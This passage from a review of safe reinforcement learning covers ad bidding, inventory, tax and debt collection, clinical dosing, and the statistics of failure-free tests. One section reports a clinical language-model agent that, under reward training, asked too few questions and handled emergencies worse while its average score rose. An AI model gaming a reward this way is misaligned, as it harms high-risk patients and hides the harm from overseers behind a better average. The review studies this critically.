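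Here $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss, $\Delta T$ is the number of experimental steps, and $L$ is the most value that a one-unit change in a bid could lose. Suppose an advertiser normally wins 1,000 units of value, so the acceptable loss is 50. If $L$ is 100 and the experiment lasts ten steps, each bid must stay within 0.05 of the usual one. The guarantee depends on $L$, which depends on assumptions about how quickly an advertiser's auction wins increase as it bids more.

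Mou and colleagues had a strong reason to experiment live, because their simulator ranked policies very differently from live tests. They ranked ten policies in the simulator and then ran them in A/B tests, which compare two policies on real traffic at the same time. The policy ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, and the one ranked third came last. The policy ranked last in the simulator won 3.8% more value than the comparison policy in live use. The simulator left out the first stage of the auction and held rival advertisers' prices fixed.

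In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, the experimental bids reduced the value won by 1.83%, well within the 5% limit. Plain random variation around the usual bid reduced it by 3.32%. These are averages, so some advertisers could have lost much more than 5%.

The researchers then trained new policies on the collected data and compared them with an existing simulator-trained method, using 1,500 advertisers. The first policy, which had learned only from the old policy's ordinary bids, did 3.20% better than the existing method. After three rounds of experiments the advantage was 3.75%, so the experiments added 0.55 percentage points. Luck in training made a bigger difference, as a separate live test of the same training method with ten random starting points gave results from 0.53% worse than the existing method to 3.01% better.

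Rawat describes a still more cautious design at Meta, by Korenkevych and colleagues. Reinforcement learning adjusts only about two dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula. Meta does not put half-trained policies on live traffic, because even slightly poor bidding could lose millions of dollars within hours. Two weeks of experiments on a fraction of the traffic reduced performance by about half a percent, and the bids in those experiments varied nearly as much as the company would accept.

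### Holding less stock without emptying the shelves

A shop needs enough stock to satisfy customers without tying up too much money and space. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three A/B tests comparing a learned ordering policy with a base-stock policy, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target level. The tests lasted several months and covered thousands of products at a large online retailer.

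| Change compared with the old policy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The policy in the first trial cut stock but did not clearly improve the reward. When the researchers replayed that trial in two simulators, the one with a more general model of deliveries reproduced the real change in stock. The second and third trials used a policy based on this model. That policy raised sales and the reward but also increased stock, so a retailer with full warehouses might have been unable to use it.

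*DeepStock* (2026) describes a newer system at Alibaba. In April 2025 the system reduced turnover time, or how long goods stay in stock, by one day for international products and two days for domestic ones. The stockout rate, or how often products run out, did not change noticeably. Alibaba estimated that it could hold 350 million RMB less stock, which would save about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs.

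Only the new policy ran in the warehouses that month, so the results for the old algorithm are a calculation of what it would have done. That calculation requires the number of customers who wanted a product that had run out. If it uses recorded sales instead, it underestimates demand and overstates how long the old algorithm's stock would have sat unsold.

Alibaba had extended the policy to all of its product-warehouse pairs, more than a million, by October 2025. Turnover time fell by 20% during the year, but this is another before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as New York's.

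*ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day field experiment with 331 products at JD.com in September 2025. The experiment tracked storage costs, turnover and how often goods were in stock. It left out the stockout rate and the losses from stockouts, because sales records could not show what would have happened if the company had ordered differently. The company reports lower costs and faster turnover, which are easier to achieve if some demand goes unmet.

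### Standard safe algorithms on planning problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on nine simulated planning problems, including managing inventory, scheduling maintenance, switching power stations on and off, blending materials and planning chemical production. In most of the tests, future conditions were fixed, so ordinary optimisation software could calculate the best possible result for comparison.

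Three of the algorithms show the range. TRPO-Lagrangian uses an adjustable penalty and limits how much each update can change the policy. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) checks the cost limit as part of each update. SAC-Lagrangian also uses an adjustable penalty, but learns from stored experience. Each cell gives the reward and then the violation score, for which the limit was 25:

| Problem | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
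|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 7,198 / 0 | 7,303 / 0 | −14,387 / 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,273 / 20 | −1,284 / 30 | −274 / 11,461 |
| Power stations | −218,334 / 9 | −236,553 / 6 | −298,228 / 153 |
| Blending | 0.03 / 190 | 0 / 190 | 524 / 33,597 |
| Chemical batches | −12 / 71 | −31 / 71 | −15 / 80 |

The units differ between problems, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On the maintenance problem, SAC-Lagrangian seems by far the cheapest, but it neglected repairs and left customers' demand unmet. On the blending problem, the two more cautious algorithms earned almost nothing and still violated the constraints.

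Ramanujam and colleagues counted a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its violation score below 25. At least one algorithm did this on five of the nine problems. The four unsolved problems included both chemical scheduling problems, where a slight change in an action can make a whole schedule impossible, and gradual learning works poorly under limits like these.

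That standard is generous. In the inventory problem, the best learned policy counted as a success with a score of 7,599, a third below the maximum of 11,266. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold scored 10,949. A learned inventory policy should therefore be compared with a well-tuned rule of this kind. The online retailer's A/B tests used such a rule as the baseline, and the learned policies improved on it by only a few percent.

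New York's design avoided much of this difficulty by using learning to estimate the value of each action and leaving the limits to ordinary optimisation software, which can enforce them exactly. Ramanujam and colleagues recommend more research on such combinations.

### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

A government can't easily try a new income tax on a random half of its citizens, so a program that learns tax policy has to train in a simulated economy. The policy it learns then depends on how the designer expects people to react.

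Suppose the program chooses a single tax rate $t$ to raise as much revenue as possible, and total reported income is proportional to $(1-t)^e$. The number $e$ measures how strongly people respond to the tax. Revenue is then proportional to

$$t\,(1-t)^e$$

and is highest when $t = 1/(1+e)$. If $e$ is 0.25, the program learns to charge 80%. If $e$ is 1, it learns to charge 50%. A program trained with the first value in a country where the second is true would raise 36% less than the best possible policy, despite having learned its simulator perfectly.

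That single number covers people who work less, hide income or move abroad. A more detailed simulator could let each person choose among these responses, but people in it could emigrate only if its designer included that option. Firms might also respond by changing wages or prices.

Setting interest rates raises a similar problem, because households and firms plan around what they expect the central bank to do. Data collected under one rule for setting rates, however much there is, may not show how people would behave under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection famous in 1976.

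### Whose risk the limit controls

Staff time is a poor measure of harm to a debtor. In New York's figures, a phone call takes 14 times as long as a warrant, so the gentler action uses up more of a limit on staff hours. The legal rules and daily maximums curb the resulting preference for warrants, but a legal warrant can still damage someone's credit over a small debt.

The drop in warrants and levies probably spared some people that harm, but it doesn't show how the program treated the people it still pursued. Government Technology's *New York State Pursues Delinquent Taxes* explains that the software might pass over a business owing $100,000 and pursue one owing $10,000, because the larger debtor may have nothing left to pay with. This is sensible for the state, but the money a levy takes may be savings or next week's rent, and the reward is the same for both.

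A private lender could have the same problem. If it rewards a policy for repayment and limits its own losses, the policy might learn to press hardest on people who will borrow from someone else to pay. The lender's losses would stay within the limit, but those borrowers would owe a more expensive debt that never appears in the lender's records.

Protecting the debtor would require a separate constraint, such as a limit on the average number of levies that leave someone unable to pay for food or housing. The department would have to collect that information, since payment records don't contain it. A minimum balance that no levy may touch would be safer than a limit on the average.

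In advertising, the budget limit protects each advertiser's money, but the 5% allowance for experiments protects advertisers only as a group. A platform could cap each advertiser's loss or compensate those who lose more. For stock, the average stockout rate can stay the same while shortages shift from busy cities to remote areas. A retailer that promises the same service everywhere would need to check the rate in each region and for essential products such as medicines or baby milk.

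## Deciding whether a result will hold outside its test

Anyone asked to approve a learned policy usually has evidence from somewhere else, such as another hospital, a different building or an earlier period in the market. Zhao sorts such evidence for healthcare into a six-step "evidence ladder". The table adds what each step would mean for a plant, and for a market or business:

| Step | Healthcare | Plant | Market or business |
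|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the state, actions and reward match the real decision? | Same, with every equipment limit written down | Same, with an agreed measure of large losses |
| Identification | Can the records show what other treatments would have done? | Use physics or small live experiments | Past prices may do for small trades, but not large ones |
| Estimation | Does the policy beat doctors on old records? | Does it beat a well-tuned controller in a simulator? | Does it beat a simple rule after costs? |
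| Stress testing | Does the result survive changes in patients and assumptions? | Add faults, bad sensors and extreme weather | Add crises, higher costs and the effect of large orders |
| Prospective study | Does care improve when staff use it? | Alternate the old and new controllers | Randomise customers, or trade small sums |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Watch for wear and modified equipment | Watch for new rivals, rules and demand |

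Formulation, stress testing and lifecycle apply outside medicine with little change. Identification changes most, because engineers can often vary a setting slightly and observe the effect, as the BCOOLER cooling policy did in 5% of its decisions. A lender or shop that relies on its records has the same identification problem as a hospital.

Zhao recommends three stages of prospective testing. The policy first runs silently, making recommendations that nobody follows, then gives staff limited advice, and then enters a controlled trial. The same order usually works in a plant, but a plasma controller that acts 10,000 times a second is too fast to start by advising people. In a market, silent running is paper trading, which doesn't show how the policy's orders would move prices.

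Zhao also argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. By that standard, a small change in water temperature needs much less evidence than a dose of anaesthetic or the sale of a large holding.

The ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao gives no data on whether policies that pass more steps do better in use. It is still a useful way to find out what a study has skipped. To judge whether a particular result will transfer, a reader can then ask five questions:

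1. Does the test contain the dangerous cases?
2. Does the simulator reproduce them?
3. Do the data cover the situations that the policy will create?
4. Will people or markets react to it?
5. Will anyone notice if conditions change, and can they restore the old system?

The order saves work. If a test has no dangerous cases, its safety score means little, however accurate the simulator.

### How much a clean record proves

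Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. They give it for more than 30 cases, so the first two rows below use the exact formula:

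| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The second row gives the upper bound on the rate of severe low glucose for the 16 patients of Wang and colleagues. The true rate could be far lower. But if a hospital treated 10,000 patients after 500 test runs without a failure, up to 60 failures would still be consistent with the test.

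Very low failure rates soon become impractical to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no failures. A hospital with 500 suitable patients a year would need 60 years to treat that many, and a single failure would raise the number required to about 47,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives 1 in 10,000 as a target for the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Showing that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests with no failures.

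Engineers often plan these demonstrations in advance and call them zero-failure tests. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), they often use few runs because each one is expensive. Thirty runs without a failure can support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. The 1,386 overlapping periods in the hedging test by Chen and colleagues amount to only about 35 separate ones. If a strategy had avoided ruin in all 1,386, treating them as independent would give a bound of 0.2%, but the bound for 35 periods is about 8%. Similarly, a cooling controller that makes over 2,000 decisions during a week-long heatwave has been tested in only one heatwave.

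*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining or comparing these bounds can mislead too. Suppose a plant has ten limits and breaks none of them in 500 runs. Adding ten bounds of 0.6% gives 6%, which is needlessly pessimistic. Counting a run as failed if it breaks any limit keeps the bound at 0.6%.

Suppose the old controller failed five times in 1,000 runs and the new one never failed in 300. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% for both, so these results don't show that the new one is worse, even though its upper bound is higher than the old one's estimated rate of 0.5%.

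### Making the dangerous cases common enough to test

Thousands of ordinary runs may include hardly any dangerous ones. If a power grid loses two lines at once in one run out of 1,000, a test of 30,000 runs would include only about 30 of these double failures.

A researcher with a simulator can instead start 300 runs with both lines already out. If the policy handles them all, its failure rate with both lines out is below about 1%. Losing both lines would then cause a failure in fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary runs.

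*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the general method of sampling dangerous cases more often and then weighting them by how common they really are. The result depends on the estimate of that frequency. If storms tend to bring down both lines together, so that double failures happen in one run out of 50, the bound rises to 1 in 5,000. The bound also covers only the danger that the researcher chose.

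Some records don't show dangerous events that patients went through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 24-hour blocks in their steroid study may miss a rapid drop in blood pressure. They call the policy "hypothesis generating", which is fair at this stage.

### A toy test with two emergencies

A test can establish little when dangerous cases are scarce, as a study of medical chatbots shows. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on three simulated tasks: renewing prescriptions, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting a drug that prevents blood clots. In each task, the model asks about the patient's findings one at a time and then chooses an action.

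The reward is a score for the action, based on how ill the patient really is, minus 0.03 for each question. In one emergency case, the best strategy is to ask four questions and order emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. After training, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.17.

The main test of diagnosis had 60 cases, of which two were high-risk. These were the average scores, with the trained versions averaged over three training runs:

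| Version of the model | All 60 cases | The two high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Trained on the final score | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Also rewarded for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

Training on the final score raised the overall average while the score on emergencies fell by more than a third. The best strategy is to ask almost four questions per case, so the model seems to have raised its average partly by asking too few. Reporting only the average would have made the training look like an improvement.

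But two cases are too few to measure the harm. Even if the model had handled both correctly, its failure rate on emergencies could still have been as high as 78%. Murphy and Saenz sampled 12 conversations per case, which shows how much the model's responses vary but adds no new patients. To show a failure rate below 10%, the model would have to handle 29 different emergencies without a mistake. At two emergencies per 60 cases, the test would need about 870 cases.

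The other tasks gave mixed results. Training on the final score also reduced the average for seven high-risk patients in the prescription task, from 0.195 to 0.032. In the clot-prevention task, the average for six high-risk patients rose from 0.396 to 0.627. Each result comes from a single training run.

A larger test would still have used patients and harm scores that the researchers invented. No clinical experts validated the scores, and the test cases came from the same simulator as the training cases. Even a perfect result would show only that the model had learned the researchers' scoring system, and Murphy and Saenz rightly say that the study can't support any claim about patient care.

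Another version scored 0.248 on the two emergencies, but it was chosen using the test results. After 20 more training steps, its score fell to 0.158.

### Why more simulator runs don't settle it

A simulator is itself a single set of assumptions, and every run repeats them. Suppose it omits or misrepresents something important in a share $q$ of real situations. The real failure rate is then

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

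$p_{\text{in}}$ is the failure rate in situations that the simulator represents well, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the failure rate in all other situations. A million simulated runs without a failure would put $p_{\text{in}}$ below 3 in a million. But if $q$ is 1% and the policy fails in half of the situations that the simulator doesn't represent well, the real failure rate is about 0.5%, and another million simulated runs would not change it.

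The study that limited blood lactate in sepsis completed 500 runs without a violation, but its simulator was built from one patient's records. The 0.6% bound on the violation rate therefore applies only to that simulated patient and can't be extended to a hospital's real patients.

Simulator results can still justify some confidence before a field test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which concerns self-driving cars, bases that initial confidence on what share of the similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. Failure-free simulation can raise this confidence, and real road miles then update it. The method also sets a minimum failure rate, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

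For many learned policies, the record of how simulated results compared with real ones is short or discouraging, as it was for Alibaba's bidding simulator. A company that has run several policies both in simulation and in real use should publish the comparison, because readers can learn more about the simulator from it than from any number of extra simulated runs.

Where no such comparison exists, engineers can replay known accidents and check whether the simulator reproduces them. They should also change the action and check whether the outcome responds correctly, because a model can predict well without using the action. BCOOLER's first neural networks did this, and *How Consistent are Clinicians?* reports a similar problem in sepsis. Its preliminary results suggest that adding clinicians' actions to a model's inputs does not significantly improve its predictions of how severe the illness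 will become. A simulator built from such a model could predict the typical patient's course accurately and still be useless for comparing treatments.

### Situations that the policy creates

A prediction model that is accurate in a new hospital can become inaccurate once a policy uses it, because the policy's choices lead patients into conditions that were rare under the old treatment. Zhao therefore measures how much of a policy remains untested by how far it differs from existing practice. By that measure, much of the vasopressin rule is untested, because the rule would have started the drug in far more patients than clinicians did.

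Dataset size is a poor guide to whether a result will hold, since millions of records may contain almost nothing about a rare treatment in a rare condition. Zhao asks researchers to report the share of decisions that lack reliable support in the data, especially in the conditions that matter most to patients.

What the system does in cases its data do not cover also matters. Zhao's options include asking for more information, choosing from a shorter list of actions and passing the decision to a person. Measuring uncertainty does not improve safety if the policy still acts as usual. An industrial plant might fall back on its old controller, and an investment fund might take a smaller position.

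### People and markets that react

Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so a hospital is testing the policy and its staff together. The same policy may have different results in a hospital with busier or less experienced staff. Patients also react to the policy. For example, those who receive a reminder every day may stop reading it.

Reactions can also distort the data that the next policy learns from. Zhao gives the example of a program that allocates a limited service. If the program gives one group less help, that group shows less benefit, which appears to justify giving the group even less. A tax office or a lender could make the same mistake with people it rarely contacts.

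A small test in a market can miss how competitors would react to wider use. A bidding policy that runs on 1% of auctions barely affects rivals, but if it ran on every auction, it could raise prices for all of them, and they could change their bids in response. A company should therefore increase the share of auctions in stages and check at each stage whether the gain per auction holds.

Operators, unlike pipes and power lines, anticipate what a controller will do. If they come to rely on it, they may be slower to notice when it goes wrong. A test that lasts a few hours, with the system's designers in the room, will not reveal this.

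### Noticing a change and switching back

A policy that worked at launch can fail later because the patients, equipment or prices have changed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of computer tools for sepsis care, lists changes in medical practice among the reasons these tools lose accuracy.

Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect a rise in the failure rate. If the rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 decisions to 1 in 1,000, there is still a 37% chance that the next 1,000 decisions will include no failures. Zhao recommends also tracking the mix of actions, the quality of the data and how often staff overrule the policy.

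These signs can appear much sooner. If doctors normally reject 10% of recommendations, they should reject about 20 out of 200. Forty rejections would be a clear warning, even if no patient had yet been harmed.

Somebody then needs the authority to stop the policy, and a working system to return to, as BCOOLER's plants had. Switching back is harder when the policy's earlier actions have lasting effects. Stopping an anaesthetic drip does not remove the drug already in the body, and switching off a trading program leaves the bank with whatever the program bought. The plan for switching back has to deal with these effects too.

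A retrained policy is a new policy, so if engineers retrain it every day, as they did with BCOOLER, no single version builds up a long record of safe operation. Evidence about fixed protections, such as an interlock or a maximum dose, stays valid longer.

### Transferring a policy, a method or a test

The claim that "it worked elsewhere" can be about the trained policy, the method that produced it or the way researchers tested it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

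A site that wants to use a policy trained elsewhere needs evidence from its own patients or equipment. The diabetes policies that met Kwon and colleagues' safety targets in training all missed them on new simulated patients. The site can check whether its records contain enough examples of the actions the policy would choose in similar situations, then run the policy without acting on its output, and then run a controlled test. Good results from other sites are a reason to begin this work but can't replace it.

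To show that a method transfers, researchers have to train new policies at several sites by the same procedure and compare each with a good simple rule. They should also report the sites where it failed and any changes they made along the way, because a setting that works on one task can fail on another. In the study by Murphy and Saenz, a bonus of 0.2 for informative questions improved the overall average in diagnosis. In the clot-prevention task, the same bonus made the model ask 4.1 questions when the best strategy needed about three, and its overall average fell below that of the untrained model. A bonus of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to the right level, so the method had to be retuned for each task.

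A way of testing can be adequate for one dataset and misleading for another, so before using it in a new setting, researchers need to know that its estimates match what happens later. In the diabetes simulations by Frost and colleagues, fitted Q-evaluation was too optimistic only when the records were averaged into blocks of time. When the records kept the actual times of decisions, it was reasonably accurate for the two main learning methods. In real hospital data, averaging reversed the order of more than 70% of the pairs of glucose readings and insulin changes they examined, so the reading that prompted a change appeared to come after it.

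Tests on live systems also depend on certain conditions. Alternating two controllers daily works for a cooling plant because the previous controller's effects fade within hours, but it would not work for warfarin, whose effects last for days. A randomised test of two bidding policies is valid only if one group's bids don't affect the other's results, which is doubtful if both groups compete in the same auctions.

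### The main cases compared

The table shows the furthest stage of testing each main case has reached. Later stages involve more contact with the real world but don't always provide a better comparison. New York's tax policy went into everyday use without a randomised test, while the online retailer's ordering policies went through three randomised tests.

| Case | Main danger | Method | Highest test reached | Main unknown |
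|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, sepsis | Too little or too much fluid or vasopressor | Learning from records, later with a penalty | Estimates from records | Effect on survival |
| Vasopressin rule, septic shock | Starting the drug at the wrong time | Learning from records | Records from 227 outside hospitals | Whether other care explains the lower death rate |
| GLUCOSE, insulin after heart surgery | Low glucose | Conservative and distributional learning | Outside records and expert review | Results if patients received its doses |
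| Wang and colleagues, insulin for type 2 diabetes | Low glucose | Patient model, records and imitation of doctors | 16 patients, no control group | Whether it beats ordinary care |
| Propofol control | Anaesthesia too deep or too light | Simulator training and a capped drip rate | 15 healthy volunteers | Performance during surgery |
| Malik's grid controller | Overloaded lines | Two-level policy with a shield | Simulator | Effect of errors in the shield's predictions |
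| BCOOLER, building cooling | Water too warm | Limits on predicted readings | Three months at each of two sites | Savings over a full year |
| DeepThermal, power station boilers | Unsafe pressure or temperature | Constrained policy, with operators deciding | Live tests of one to two hours | Whether the gain lasts |
| JSR distillation column | Wrong liquid level | Simulator training, with interlocks | Almost a year live, then formal adoption | How often people or interlocks stepped in |
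| TCV plasma | Loss of position | Simulator training with penalties | Live experiments | Failure rate over repeated runs |
| DIII-D plasma | Sudden loss of the plasma | Reward based on predicted instability | Live experiments | Benefit over comparable runs |
| Options market maker | Rare large losses | Distributional learning with CVaR | Backtest on 2018–2023 prices | Results in a different crisis |
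| New York tax collection | Overloaded staff, unlawful steps | Constrained policy with legal rules | Everyday use | How much revenue it added, and the harm to debtors |
| Alibaba bidding | Wasted budgets | Small live experiments near the usual bid | Randomised live tests | Losses of individual advertisers |
| Online retailer's stock | Empty shelves or excess stock | Learned ordering policy | Three randomised live tests | Whether it can raise sales without extra stock |
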